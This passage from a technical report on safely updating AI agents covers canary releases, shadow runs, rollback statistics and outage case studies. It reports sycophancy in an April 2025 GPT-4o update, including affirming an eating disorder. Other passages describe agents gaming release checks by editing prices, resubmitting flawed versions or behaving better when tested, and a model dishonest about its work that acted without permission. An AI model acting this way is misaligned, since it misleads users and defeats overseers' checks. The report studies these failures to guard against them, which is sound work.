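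The coding agent should not run these tests or select the results. It chose the training data, it may have tuned the model to the evaluation tools it could reach, and after the swap its successor would run on the model being tested. The tests should also come before any customer uses the new model. If the agent overwrites a checkpoint that several services share, a gradual release is impossible, so the shop should store the candidate separately, keep the old weights, and move one service at a time after approval.

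Full recertification would be too expensive for a shop that retrained its model every night. The shop could save money by running the automated tests on checkpoints during training, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends, and discarding bad candidates before people spend time on them. It could also retrain only once a month. Training the model on a missing query format can usually wait that long, or an engineer can add the format to the application's prompt in the meantime.

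## Kernel changes: how a CrowdStrike data file crashed Windows

AIGA's update classes run from data to the kernel, which suggests that data is the safest to change and the kernel the most dangerous. On 19 July 2024, a data file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. People, not an AI system, had written the update for ordinary security software, and the kernel involved was the core of Windows rather than the protected core of an AI agent. The case still matters for agents because the update contained no program code, so a gate that sorted updates by file type would have put it in the lowest class.

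### The missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of attack. It includes a driver, a program that runs inside the Windows kernel and starts early to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. The sensor's code changes only when CrowdStrike releases a new version. Between versions, small "channel files" tell the sensor what behaviour to look for. These files change several times a day, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) correctly stresses that their content "is not code or a kernel driver", but the driver reads that content inside the kernel.

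Each detection rule in a channel file is like a completed form. The sensor's code determines which fields the form has, and CrowdStrike's engineers fill them in with patterns to match. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new form in sensor version 7.11, released that February:

1. The form's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
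2. Every rule used in testing had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April also left the field open.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21.
4. A program called the Content Validator checked the rules against the form's definition, which promised 21 values, and passed them.
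5. On customers' computers, the driver tried to fetch the twenty-first value from a list of 20. It read the memory just past the end of the list, treated the contents as an address, and tried to read from that address, which was invalid. Windows crashed.

The driver checked that the address wasn't zero, but not that the list had a twenty-first entry. If an ordinary program made this mistake, only that program would crash, and the user could reopen it. Kernel code cannot fail and restart in that way, as Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains, so the whole computer crashed.

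CrowdStrike had released the rules based on a stress test in March, its trust in the validator and the four earlier successes. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because the validator compared the file with a description of the sensor rather than the sensor itself, and the earlier successes did not show whether a rule that used field 21 would work.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

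CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet downloaded the file. The others had already saved it to disk, and many crashed at each restart before they could download the good version. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert* (2024) advised customers to restart the machine and, if that failed, to start it in a limited mode and delete the file by hand. According to Microsoft's *KB5042421*, some machines recovered after several restarts, while others needed a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of the usual number of sensors were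 online.

Rollback therefore depends on a part of the system that still works after the update fails. MOSS can roll back after a crash because the program that restores the old version runs outside the agent's container.

CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also keep their computers one or two versions behind. Channel files skipped these stages, so customers running older sensors still received the faulty file, and their computers were at risk if the sensor was version 7.11 or later.

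A canary release of the file would almost certainly have caught the fault, because the file crashed machines so quickly. If the first group had been one in a thousand of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed. The staged release of the sensor code had not caught the fault, because no rule yet used the twenty-first value. A staged release tests code only with the data that exists at the time, so later data may need a staged release of its own.

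### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike has since changed how it builds, tests and releases its software. Its build tools now reject a sensor whose code supplies the wrong number of values, and the driver checks the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike also prepared the driver fix for existing sensors from version 7.11 onwards. Automated tests put a specific pattern in every field, and each new rule is tested further before release. CrowdStrike then sends rules to successively larger groups of machines, waiting after each step, and customers can choose when and where to accept them.

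CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that sensors can now detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode by themselves. This addresses the reason the outage lasted so long. Customers can also keep a machine on a particular version of the content. The length check is probably the most useful repair to the code, because it works even if every earlier check has missed the error.

Microsoft has since called for all updates to security products to be gradual. It also planned a July 2025 private preview of Windows features that let such products run outside the kernel.

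### Similar outages at Google and Cloudflare

An outage at Google on 12 June 2025 followed nearly the same course. According to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025), engineers had released new code region by region. The faulty part never ran during that rollout, because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. A policy with blank fields then entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. The program that checks customers' quotas read the blanks and went into a crash loop in every region.

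The outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 is closer to self-modification, because a machine produced the faulty file. Cloudflare routes traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. Every five minutes, a program regenerated the list of features that the model uses and sent it to the whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions made the program list features more than once, so the list grew from its usual 60 or so entries to more than the 200 that Cloudflare's traffic-handling software would accept. That software crashed instead of rejecting the list, and visitors saw error pages. Most traffic was flowing again three hours after the first errors.

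Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Only part of the database produced bad lists at first, so good and bad lists alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack. The gradual release covered the database but not the lists it produced, so each bad list still went to the whole network at once.

Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but the model gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away real visitors. A health check like the one in MOSS would not have detected this failure.

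Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company released software in stages but sent configuration changes worldwide in seconds. A second outage, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. It began when Cloudflare rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. A slow release can leave customers open to attack, but Cloudflare concluded that near-instant releases are rarely necessary. By May 2026, it had moved most of its internal configuration changes to staged releases with automatic rollback.

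That programme of repairs contributed to another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task meant to remove customers' internet address ranges when they asked to leave a service. A badly formed query returned every customer's ranges, and the task began deleting them all. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customer data without anyone's explicit input. The deletions spread gradually, and an engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, after it had withdrawn 25% of the ranges. Restoring them took more than four hours, partly because affected customers had lost different combinations of settings.

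### Classify an update by what reads it

A scheme based on file type would classify CrowdStrike's file, Google's policy and Cloudflare's list as data, but their risk came from the programs that read them.

| Update | Program that read it | Why a failure mattered |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's detection rules | A driver in the Windows kernel | A crash stopped the whole computer |
| Google's policy | The quota checker in every region | The same data triggered the fault everywhere |
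| Cloudflare's feature list | The software that handles web traffic | Requests could not reach customers' sites |

An operator should therefore ask which program will read an update, what that program is allowed to do, and what else stops if the program fails. Checking privileges alone is not enough. Cloudflare's software mattered because so much traffic depended on it, not because it ran in the kernel.

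Suppose the online shop keeps its refund limits in a spreadsheet, which the agent's kernel reads to decide when a payment needs human approval. If someone leaves the limit for Norway blank, the kernel might crash, refuse every Norwegian refund or treat the blank as no limit. A check of the code's fingerprint would not detect the problem, because the code would be unchanged. The spreadsheet should therefore get the same review as the kernel, while product descriptions that the kernel never reads can stay in a lower update class.

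This matters more when the system proposes its own updates. Suppose the kernel blocks any refund larger than the item's catalogue price. An agent that is allowed to edit prices could raise its own limit without touching the kernel. It could also accidentally find a mismatch between what a validator accepts and what the program can handle, as CrowdStrike's engineers did after four successful releases. This becomes more likely with each edit the agent tries.

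CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* discusses how the company protects channel files from tampering, but the file that crashed Windows was genuine, so checking its authenticity could not have prevented the crash.

Fully recertifying a system after every data update is impractical, because privileged programs read a great deal of data and updates can arrive several times a day. It is better to make those programs safe for any input they might receive. Cloudflare's software, for example, now keeps the last good file if it can't read a new one. With such protection, routine updates can reasonably go through a lighter process. But this protection mainly guards against malformed data. A program can still read a refund limit of 50,000 euros entered by mistake for 50, so changes to values that control permissions still need approval.

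### Who may change a core that the agent must not change

AIGA forbids agents to modify their kernels but has no procedure for people to repair those kernels. The CrowdStrike case shows why people need one. The privileged code that lacked a length check had passed its tests and run for months. CrowdStrike could block further bad files by allowing only wildcards in field 21, but repairing the driver required new code. If nobody could change an agent's kernel, its operator would have to foresee every dangerous input and filter it out.

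Windows is a useful model for dividing this authority. CrowdStrike writes its driver and submits it to Microsoft's certification programme, which requires tests such as feeding the driver malformed inputs. Microsoft scans the driver before signing it, and customers decide when to install the new sensor. An AI agent could similarly report a fault or even draft a patch, but a maintainer would review the patch, a separate body would sign it and the operator would install it. The agent would hold none of the credentials for these steps.

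Certification used the channel files available at the time of testing, and the driver kept its certificate as new files arrived. An agent's operator should avoid this weakness by having the kernel's certificate specify what data it covers, and by requiring another review when new data falls outside those bounds.

A smaller kernel would need fewer repairs. Microsoft recommends that security companies keep only data collection and enforcement in the Windows kernel and read content files outside it, where a crash is recoverable. CrowdStrike replies that attackers operate inside the kernel, so defenders need access to it too. This disagreement matters less for AI agents. Falcon has to run on the computer it protects, but an agent's kernel can run on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter, so a crash in the agent or its kernel need not bring down the other.

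The operator must also decide what happens when the kernel fails. If Cloudflare's bot detector has no usable file, the company lets traffic through, since a few bots do less harm than an outage. The shop's agent should instead stop paying refunds until the kernel is working again, because a late refund does less harm than paying refunds without a limit. The choice would be harder for an agent that controls hospital equipment, because stopping could cause harm.

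Staff also need to be able to reach repair tools in an emergency. In late 2025, Cloudflare's security controls kept staff from tools they needed, and some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. Only a handful of people had emergency access. Cloudflare has since built backup routes into 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 staff. Wider access speeds up repairs, but it also creates more credentials that an attacker, or an AI agent with access to company systems, could misuse.

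Letting emergency credentials stop the agent or restore an approved version of the kernel and its data, but never install anything new, could limit this danger. Those powers would have been enough in both main cases here, since Cloudflare recovered by restoring an earlier feature list and CrowdStrike's customers recovered by removing the bad file. Fixing a security hole in the kernel would require new code, but the shop could keep the agent switched off until the usual people had reviewed and signed the patch.

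## Canary releases and shadow runs: a robot upgrade pipeline and the sample sizes needed

CrowdStrike's file would probably have failed a canary release within minutes, but many faults are rarer or take longer to appear. Whether a staged release reveals them depends on what the new version is allowed to do and how often people use it before the release widens.

According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Preventing the rest requires other safeguards.

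Shadow runs and canaries suit different parts of a system. Cox, Coutino and colleagues (2023) explain this for naval radar in *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems*. Two versions of a program that interprets signals can process the same signal side by side, so the new one can run in shadow mode. But a program that shapes the outgoing beam has to control the antenna before anyone can see how well it works, so they suggest a canary that starts on ships in training. An AI agent usually does both kinds of work. The online shop's agent can judge a refund claim in shadow mode, but nobody learns how a customer responds to its decision until it acts.

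### Seven stages for a robot's new skills

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, built a staged release process for a robot arm whose skills keep changing. The robot's planner and core memory stay fixed. Each skill, such as grasping an object, is a separate module with numbered versions. A new version may come from further training, from code written by a language model or from an engineer, and it goes through the same seven stages in each case:

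1. **Registration.** The system records the new version, its origin and the permissions it needs, but the robot cannot use it yet.
2. **Compatibility checks.** The system checks whether the planner can still call the skill, whether the safety rules cover everything it might do, whether it behaves acceptably compared with the old version, and whether the robot could recover if it failed.
3. **Sandbox tests.** The new version attempts standard tasks in isolation, with added noise, delays and missing tools.
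4. **Shadow run.** Both versions receive the same live inputs, but only the old one controls the robot.
5. **Gated activation.** The new version takes over if its results meet the thresholds for that setting. A robot that works beside people has stricter thresholds and may need human approval.
6. **Monitoring.** The system tracks failures, rule violations and other anomalies.
7. **Rollback and audit.** If the new version deteriorates, the system restores the old one and records what happened.

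The process has no separate canary release because it covers only one robot. An operator with a fleet could add a canary release at stage five by activating the new version on a few robots first.

An example from the paper shows why the second stage includes recovery. Suppose a new grasping skill grips 40% harder and skips a check that the object is lined up with the gripper. It works faster and succeeds more often, and every grip stays below the force limit, so it would pass a canary that measured only speed and errors. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the robot's recovery procedure depends on the skipped check.

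### What the robot experiment found

Qin and colleagues tested the process on a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. For each of the three skills, they prepared six good upgrades and eight faulty ones. The compatibility checks passed all 18 good upgrades and stopped 18 of the 24 faulty ones. The other six faulty upgrades had faults just small enough to pass these checks, and later stages caught them.

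The researchers then compared three policies over six rounds of upgrades, with 15 runs of each.

| Policy | Task success in the final round | Unsafe activations in the final round | Rule violations in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every upgrade | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Use the staged process | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The staged process had a clear safety benefit but kept only about a quarter of the improvement in task success. Qin and colleagues call the success rates comparable, and 15 runs are too few to establish the size of the difference. The 90 rounds without an unsafe activation also do not show that the true risk is zero. A process that made an unsafe activation in 3% of rounds would still have a 6% chance of completing all 90 without one.

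Shadow runs found 40% of the problems detected before activation. In an average run, the sandbox tests found 48 problems and the shadow run found another 32. Of those 32, eight involved a skill that kept retrying under live timing and 17 were conflicts with the safety rules. Neither kind of problem had appeared in the sandbox tests.

One upgrade can cause several detections, so the 40% figure is not the share of faulty upgrades that would have reached the robot without a shadow run. A better measure is the share of activated upgrades that would have been unsafe if the process had skipped a stage. Qin and colleagues estimated this mostly from the logs of the full process. They reran two of the reduced versions, one without shadow runs and one without monitoring, and the results were within two percentage points of the estimates.

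| Process | Unsafe activations | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0% | 79.6% |
| No shadow run | 6.2% | 74.1% |
| No sandbox tests | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| No monitoring | 10.4% | 52.1% |
| No recovery check | 4.0% | 58.3% |

By this measure, the sandbox tests and the shadow run were both useful, but the sandbox tests mattered more. Removing either hardly changed task success, so an operator who watched only that score would see little reason to keep them.

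To test rollback, the researchers activated upgrades and then added sensor noise, slower motors, unfamiliar object positions or all of these at once. Rollback restored safe operation in 191 of 240 attempts, so about one in five failed. It would probably fail more often on real robots, because the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm may be holding something heavy when the old version takes over.

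The experiment's main weakness is that the same researchers planted the faults and designed the checks. Their grasping and placing faults fell into categories that the checks were meant to cover. A robot that trains its own skills could develop a fault that nobody anticipated, such as a way of earning a high score without doing the task. Relaxing the thresholds by 10% also halved the share of faulty upgrades that the compatibility checks stopped, from 75% to 37.5%, though the later stages still prevented any unsafe activations.

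### One certificate for many versions

During a staged release, the old and new versions are both in use, and it may be unclear which one a robot's certificate covers. If the certificate depends on a cryptographic fingerprint of everything the robot runs, every canary release invalidates it. Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026), in *ICAN-DEPLOY*, point out that a fleet of a million self-driving vehicles with weekly upgrades would create about a million new identities a week.

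They solve this by computing the fingerprint from the robot's standing prompt, safety rules, assigned persona, runtime software and list of skill names, but not from the skills' version numbers. Upgrading "grasp" from version 1.0 to 1.1 therefore leaves the fingerprint unchanged, but adding a skill called "throw" changes it.

On a simulated arm, the fingerprint stayed the same through 100 canaries. When the researchers included version numbers in the fingerprint, every canary produced three different fingerprints. Both results were predictable, since a fingerprint reflects only the information included in it. In a more useful test, the researchers crashed the monitoring software during 50 canaries. The system returned to the old version every time with a special safeguard in place, but the trial version stayed active in all 50 without it.

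A stable fingerprint is convenient for record-keeping, but it is weak evidence of safety. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that version 1.42 of a skill may behave completely differently from version 1.0 under the same fingerprint. The fingerprint proposed in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* instead changes whenever the agent does. An operator could use both kinds, one to identify the agent and the other to identify the exact version that passed the tests. If the shop's agent then rewrote its refund routine, it would no longer be approved, though it would keep its name and history.

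ICAN-DEPLOY also promotes a new version by default if nobody used it during the canary, which is risky. Each canary in the experiment lasted 30 seconds and included five grasp requests. That was enough to test the fingerprint, but it provides very little evidence about whether a new grasping skill is safe.

### How many uses a canary needs

If a fault occurs independently in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* uses is

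1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A fault that affects one use in 100,000 has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 10,000 uses. It would take about 300,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

The same formula gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible after a clean canary. With 95% confidence, *n* uses without a fault rule out only rates above

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation is good once *n* is more than about 30.

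| Uses without a fault | Highest plausible fault rate | Where this number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | The Harness's forward trial of a new rule |
| 5 | 45% | One canary in the ICAN-DEPLOY experiment |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Five days of refund requests at the shop |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Five months of refund requests at the shop |

A canary on 1% of the shop's 2,000 daily refund requests gives the new version only 20 uses a day, so reaching 10,000 uses would take 500 days. With the same 1% share, a service with 100 million requests a day would reach 300,000 uses in about seven hours. Small canaries therefore work much better for very large companies than for the shop, which would need to give the new version a larger share of requests or accept weaker evidence.

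These figures also assume that staff recognise the fault when it happens and that the old version never has it. Usually both versions make some mistakes, so the canary has to detect a difference in error rates. According to *canary analysis* (2018), Google's automated system tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than a control group, not whether either is healthy in absolute terms.

Suppose the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting an increase in wrongful refunds, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting an increase from 1% to 3% would take about 600 requests in each group, or a month at 20 requests a day per group. Detecting an increase from 1% to 1.1% would take about 128,500 in each group, or more than 17 years at the same rate.

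Staff will want to look at the results before the month ends. If they apply an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first alarm, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 19%. Google's *Canarying Releases* notes that a good canary process must pass good releases as well as catch bad ones. Lonkar would therefore use either a statistical test designed for repeated checks or a fixed limit, such as stopping after the third wrongful refund.

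An agent can resubmit a flawed upgrade to a canary release, just as it can to a review panel. A version that fails in one use in a hundred has a 37% chance of completing 100 uses without a fault. If the agent submits five slightly different versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 90%. The shop should count failed attempts as evidence about the next version, or require a longer canary after each failure.

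### Evidence-Governed Evolution

A canary release reveals dramatic failures but is a poor way to establish that a new version is nearly as good as the old one. Lonkar's method, Evidence-Governed Evolution, checks this before the canary begins by running the frozen candidate and a comparison version on the same fresh cases. For an ability that must not decline, the comparison version is the fixed reference.

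Testing both versions on the same cases removes some of the luck, because a difficult case is difficult for both. Suppose the shop wants to switch to a cheaper language model, and its score for handling fraudulent claims must not fall by more than 0.02. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the difference on each case is between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to stray from the true average. With 95% confidence,

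true difference ≥ observed difference − √(2 ln 20 / *n*).

If the two models do equally well on the test cases, the observed difference is zero. The shop can then rule out a loss of more than 0.02 only if the square root is at most 0.02, which requires

*n* ≥ 2 ln 20 / 0.02² ≈ 14,979 cases.

The inequality assumes the scores vary as much as possible, so this figure is often higher than necessary. If each answer is either right or wrong, and the models differ on 10% of cases and each model is right on half of those, a bound that uses the measured variation requires about 3,350 cases. Either number is feasible for a company that can rerun old claims overnight, provided it knows the right answer to each.

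Another AI model usually scores the answers, and it may favour the new model's style. Lonkar's method therefore includes calibration, in which a more trustworthy procedure, such as a panel of people who don't know which model wrote which answer, scores a separate sample. The evaluators use these scores to estimate how much the AI scorer favours the new model, then subtract a cautious upper estimate of that bias.

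Calibration takes a lot of human work. Suppose the shop divides both the 0.02 margin and the 5% risk of error equally between the main test and the calibration, and finds no bias. It then needs about 73,800 cases for the main test and 295,100 for calibration. If people took three minutes over each calibration case, they would need more than 14,700 hours, or about nine working years. The shop would also have to repeat the calibration for each candidate.

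Later candidates need even more cases. Lonkar's method limits the risk of accepting any bad update over the agent's lifetime to 5%, so it gives each new candidate a smaller share of that risk. The hundredth candidate's share is a ten-thousandth of the first's. In one of Lonkar's examples, with three tests and a much looser margin of 0.10, the first candidate needs 84,564 cases per test and the hundredth needs 231,929.

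These numbers make the full method impractical for an agent like Hope, which attempted about nine edits a day. The method suits rare and important changes such as model swaps, especially where a program can easily check the answers. For routine edits, an operator could keep the frozen candidates, fresh cases and fixed reference, and accept less certainty about small losses.

Lonkar's only evidence comes from simulated campaigns of ten candidates each, in which the harmful candidates lowered the true score by 0.10. When the evaluator overrated candidates by 0.25, a gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while the calibrated gate accepted none. With 5,000 cases per sample, the calibrated gate also rejected about a third of the good updates, but this problem disappeared at 20,000 cases.

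Calibration helps only if its sample resembles the cases in the main test. In another simulation, the evaluator overrated harmful candidates by 0.25 in the main test but by only 0.05 in the calibration sample. The gate therefore subtracted only 0.05, which made a loss of 0.10 look like a gain of 0.10, and it accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. The shop could make this mistake by calibrating on claims with obvious answers and then testing on disputed ones.

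Average scores also can't reliably reveal rare disasters. A fault that shows one customer in 100,000 someone else's address lowers an average score by at most 0.00001, far too little for any of these tests to detect. Lonkar recommends separate limits for such events, so that a good average can't compensate for them.

### Replacing the reference version

A fixed reference eventually goes out of date. The shop's reference version may rely on a model that its supplier has withdrawn, or lack abilities that customers now expect. Lonkar would let the shop replace it only after a separate test that compares the new reference with the old one.

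Let ε be the loss that the shop permits against the current reference, and let ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on be the further losses that it permitted at each replacement. After *K* replacements, the largest permitted loss against the original version is

ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K.

If the shop replaces the reference every three months, it will make 12 replacements in three years. With every tolerance at 0.02, the permitted loss is then 13 × 0.02 = 0.26, so a score that started at 0.95 could fall to 0.69 without failing a test. This is an upper limit and not a forecast, since some updates will improve the score. The shop could reduce the permitted loss by replacing the reference less often. It could also set ρ to zero, but a new reference would then have to be measurably better than the old one, because a test with a limited number of cases cannot confirm that two versions are exactly equal.

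Statisticians have studied this kind of decline in medicine, where they call it bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to software that makes medical predictions. Accuracy regularly declined under simple approval rules. Rules that limited the number or share of bad approvals over time controlled the decline and still approved most beneficial updates.

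A fixed reference does not protect improvements made after it was set. If the reference scores 0.80 for handling fraudulent claims and later updates raise the score to 0.95, a new update could lower it to 0.79 and still pass. The shop could prevent this by also testing each update against the current version, with a somewhat larger tolerance.

These guarantees, like those of Wang and colleagues' gates, depend on the cases staying much the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for preventing bio-creep also lose their protection when the data change.

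### What each stage misses

| Stage | What it can miss | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Faults that depend on live inputs or timing | Customers describe a problem in words that the test cases don't include |
| Shadow run | The consequences of actions that the new version never takes | Nobody sees how a customer would answer its question |
| Canary | Rare, delayed, fleet-wide and group-specific harm | The routine fails only for gift cards |
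| Monitoring | Harm that nobody measures | A customer with a valid claim gives up, and the case looks resolved |
| Rollback | Effects outside the system | The refund has already reached a fraudster's bank account |

The main advantage of a shadow run is its sample size. The new version can judge all 2,000 refund requests a day without affecting anyone, so in five days it covers as many requests as a 1% canary would in 500 days. Staff can also concentrate on cases where the two versions disagree. If that happens on 5% of requests, they have 100 cases a day to read, although they will miss any mistake both versions make.

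Long conversations are harder to test this way. If the old version offers a refund and the new one would have asked for a photo, the customer's next message responds to the offer, not to the request for a photo. If the versions choose the same action 90% of the time at each step, the chance that all of their first ten actions match is only 35%. Once they differ, the shop could use a simulated customer for the rest of the conversation, as Qin and colleagues used a simulator for the robot, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulation was.

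A canary shows real consequences, but only those that occur during the trial and among the people in it. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent behaved safely for 60 rounds before it collapsed, so it would have passed a 50-round canary. If the shop has 50 business customers in Norway, a random 1% canary has a 61% chance of including none of them. Including customers from each important group would solve that problem, but only for groups that someone thought to list.

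Other harms appear only when most of the fleet has changed. A thousand agents that all reorder stock a day early could empty a supplier's warehouse, though a single agent doing so would cause no trouble. Fraudsters may also ignore a weakness that affects one request in a hundred but exploit it heavily once it affects every request. The shop should therefore widen the release in several steps and keep monitoring after the last one. The monitors also have to measure the right thing, as OpenAI learned when a GPT-4o update passed its staged tests despite a problem they didn't measure.

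All these stages work less well on a system that can recognise a test and behave better during it than in ordinary use.

Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before the canary starts and restricting them more tightly than the rest. The shop could wait 24 hours before paying any refund the new version approves. If staff found a fault within that time, they could cancel the payments as well as restore the old version. A leaked address can't be taken back, so the new version shouldn't be able to send addresses to anyone during the canary.

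## A model update that passed its staged tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Unlike CrowdStrike, it ran a small trial first, and the results favoured the update. The company withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to tell people what they wanted to hear.

Besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

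The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

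### How the training changed

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory.

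Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a change in weighting can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight *w* and approval has the rest, the honest answer wins when

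0.8*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) > 0.6*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*),

which is true only if *w* is above two thirds. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.7 changes nothing about which answer wins, but lowering it to 0.6 makes training favour flattery.

### What each check found

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
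| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |
| Small trial on users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for a while, but the release process did not yet include their research on related problems.

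The trial was an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users and compares the results. User approval is a sensible way to detect many faults, since someone who receives broken code has a reason to click thumbs-down. But someone who hears that their terrible business plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up, so flattery could raise the approval score.

Testing with more users would not have corrected that, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias that flattery introduces. Suppose people approve of 80% of the old version's answers. The new version's worse advice lowers approval by two percentage points, but its flattery raises it by five, so its true approval rate is 83%. With 100 ratings per version, the worse model has about a 70% chance of getting the higher approval rate. With 1,000 ratings the chance is 96%, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain.

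OpenAI had rewarded the model during training for earning thumbs-up ratings, then used such ratings to help test whether the model was better. A good result therefore partly reflected that the training had worked as designed. The ratings were immediate, whereas the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

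The expert testers were the only check that came close to finding the problem. Some were concerned about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' vague sense that something was wrong was enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

That decision was less obviously wrong at the time. Testers may have similar doubts about many updates that turn out fine, in which case letting any doubt block a release would hold back many good updates. It would have been better to test the doubt by writing 100 messages in which a user describes a reckless plan, then counting how often each version endorsed it. This would have been more informative than any number of thumbs ratings. If endorsements rose from 10% to 30%, the test would have about a 97% chance of detecting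 the increase.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to expert testers and announce even subtle updates. Some updates would go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they may differ from the people most vulnerable to flattery.

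Later measurements are encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the sycophancy score on fixed test messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The two methods roughly agree, which suggests that the test messages capture behavior that occurs in real use. However, the comparison was with the August version of GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure how bad the April version was. *GPT-5s Are Alive* also raises the concern that training against obvious flattery could produce a subtler kind, which would be harder to detect.

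OpenAI also widened its testing. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety report for an incremental update, and includes tests of deception and of mental health conversations with simulated users. Some users still find ChatGPT sycophantic. A journalist's informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* gave a different impression, though there were only five, too few to settle the matter.

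The best evidence that OpenAI's release rules changed is its cancellation in September 2026 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy but worse in two other respects: it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In April 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and poor results would probably not have stopped a launch.

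### Three faults at Anthropic

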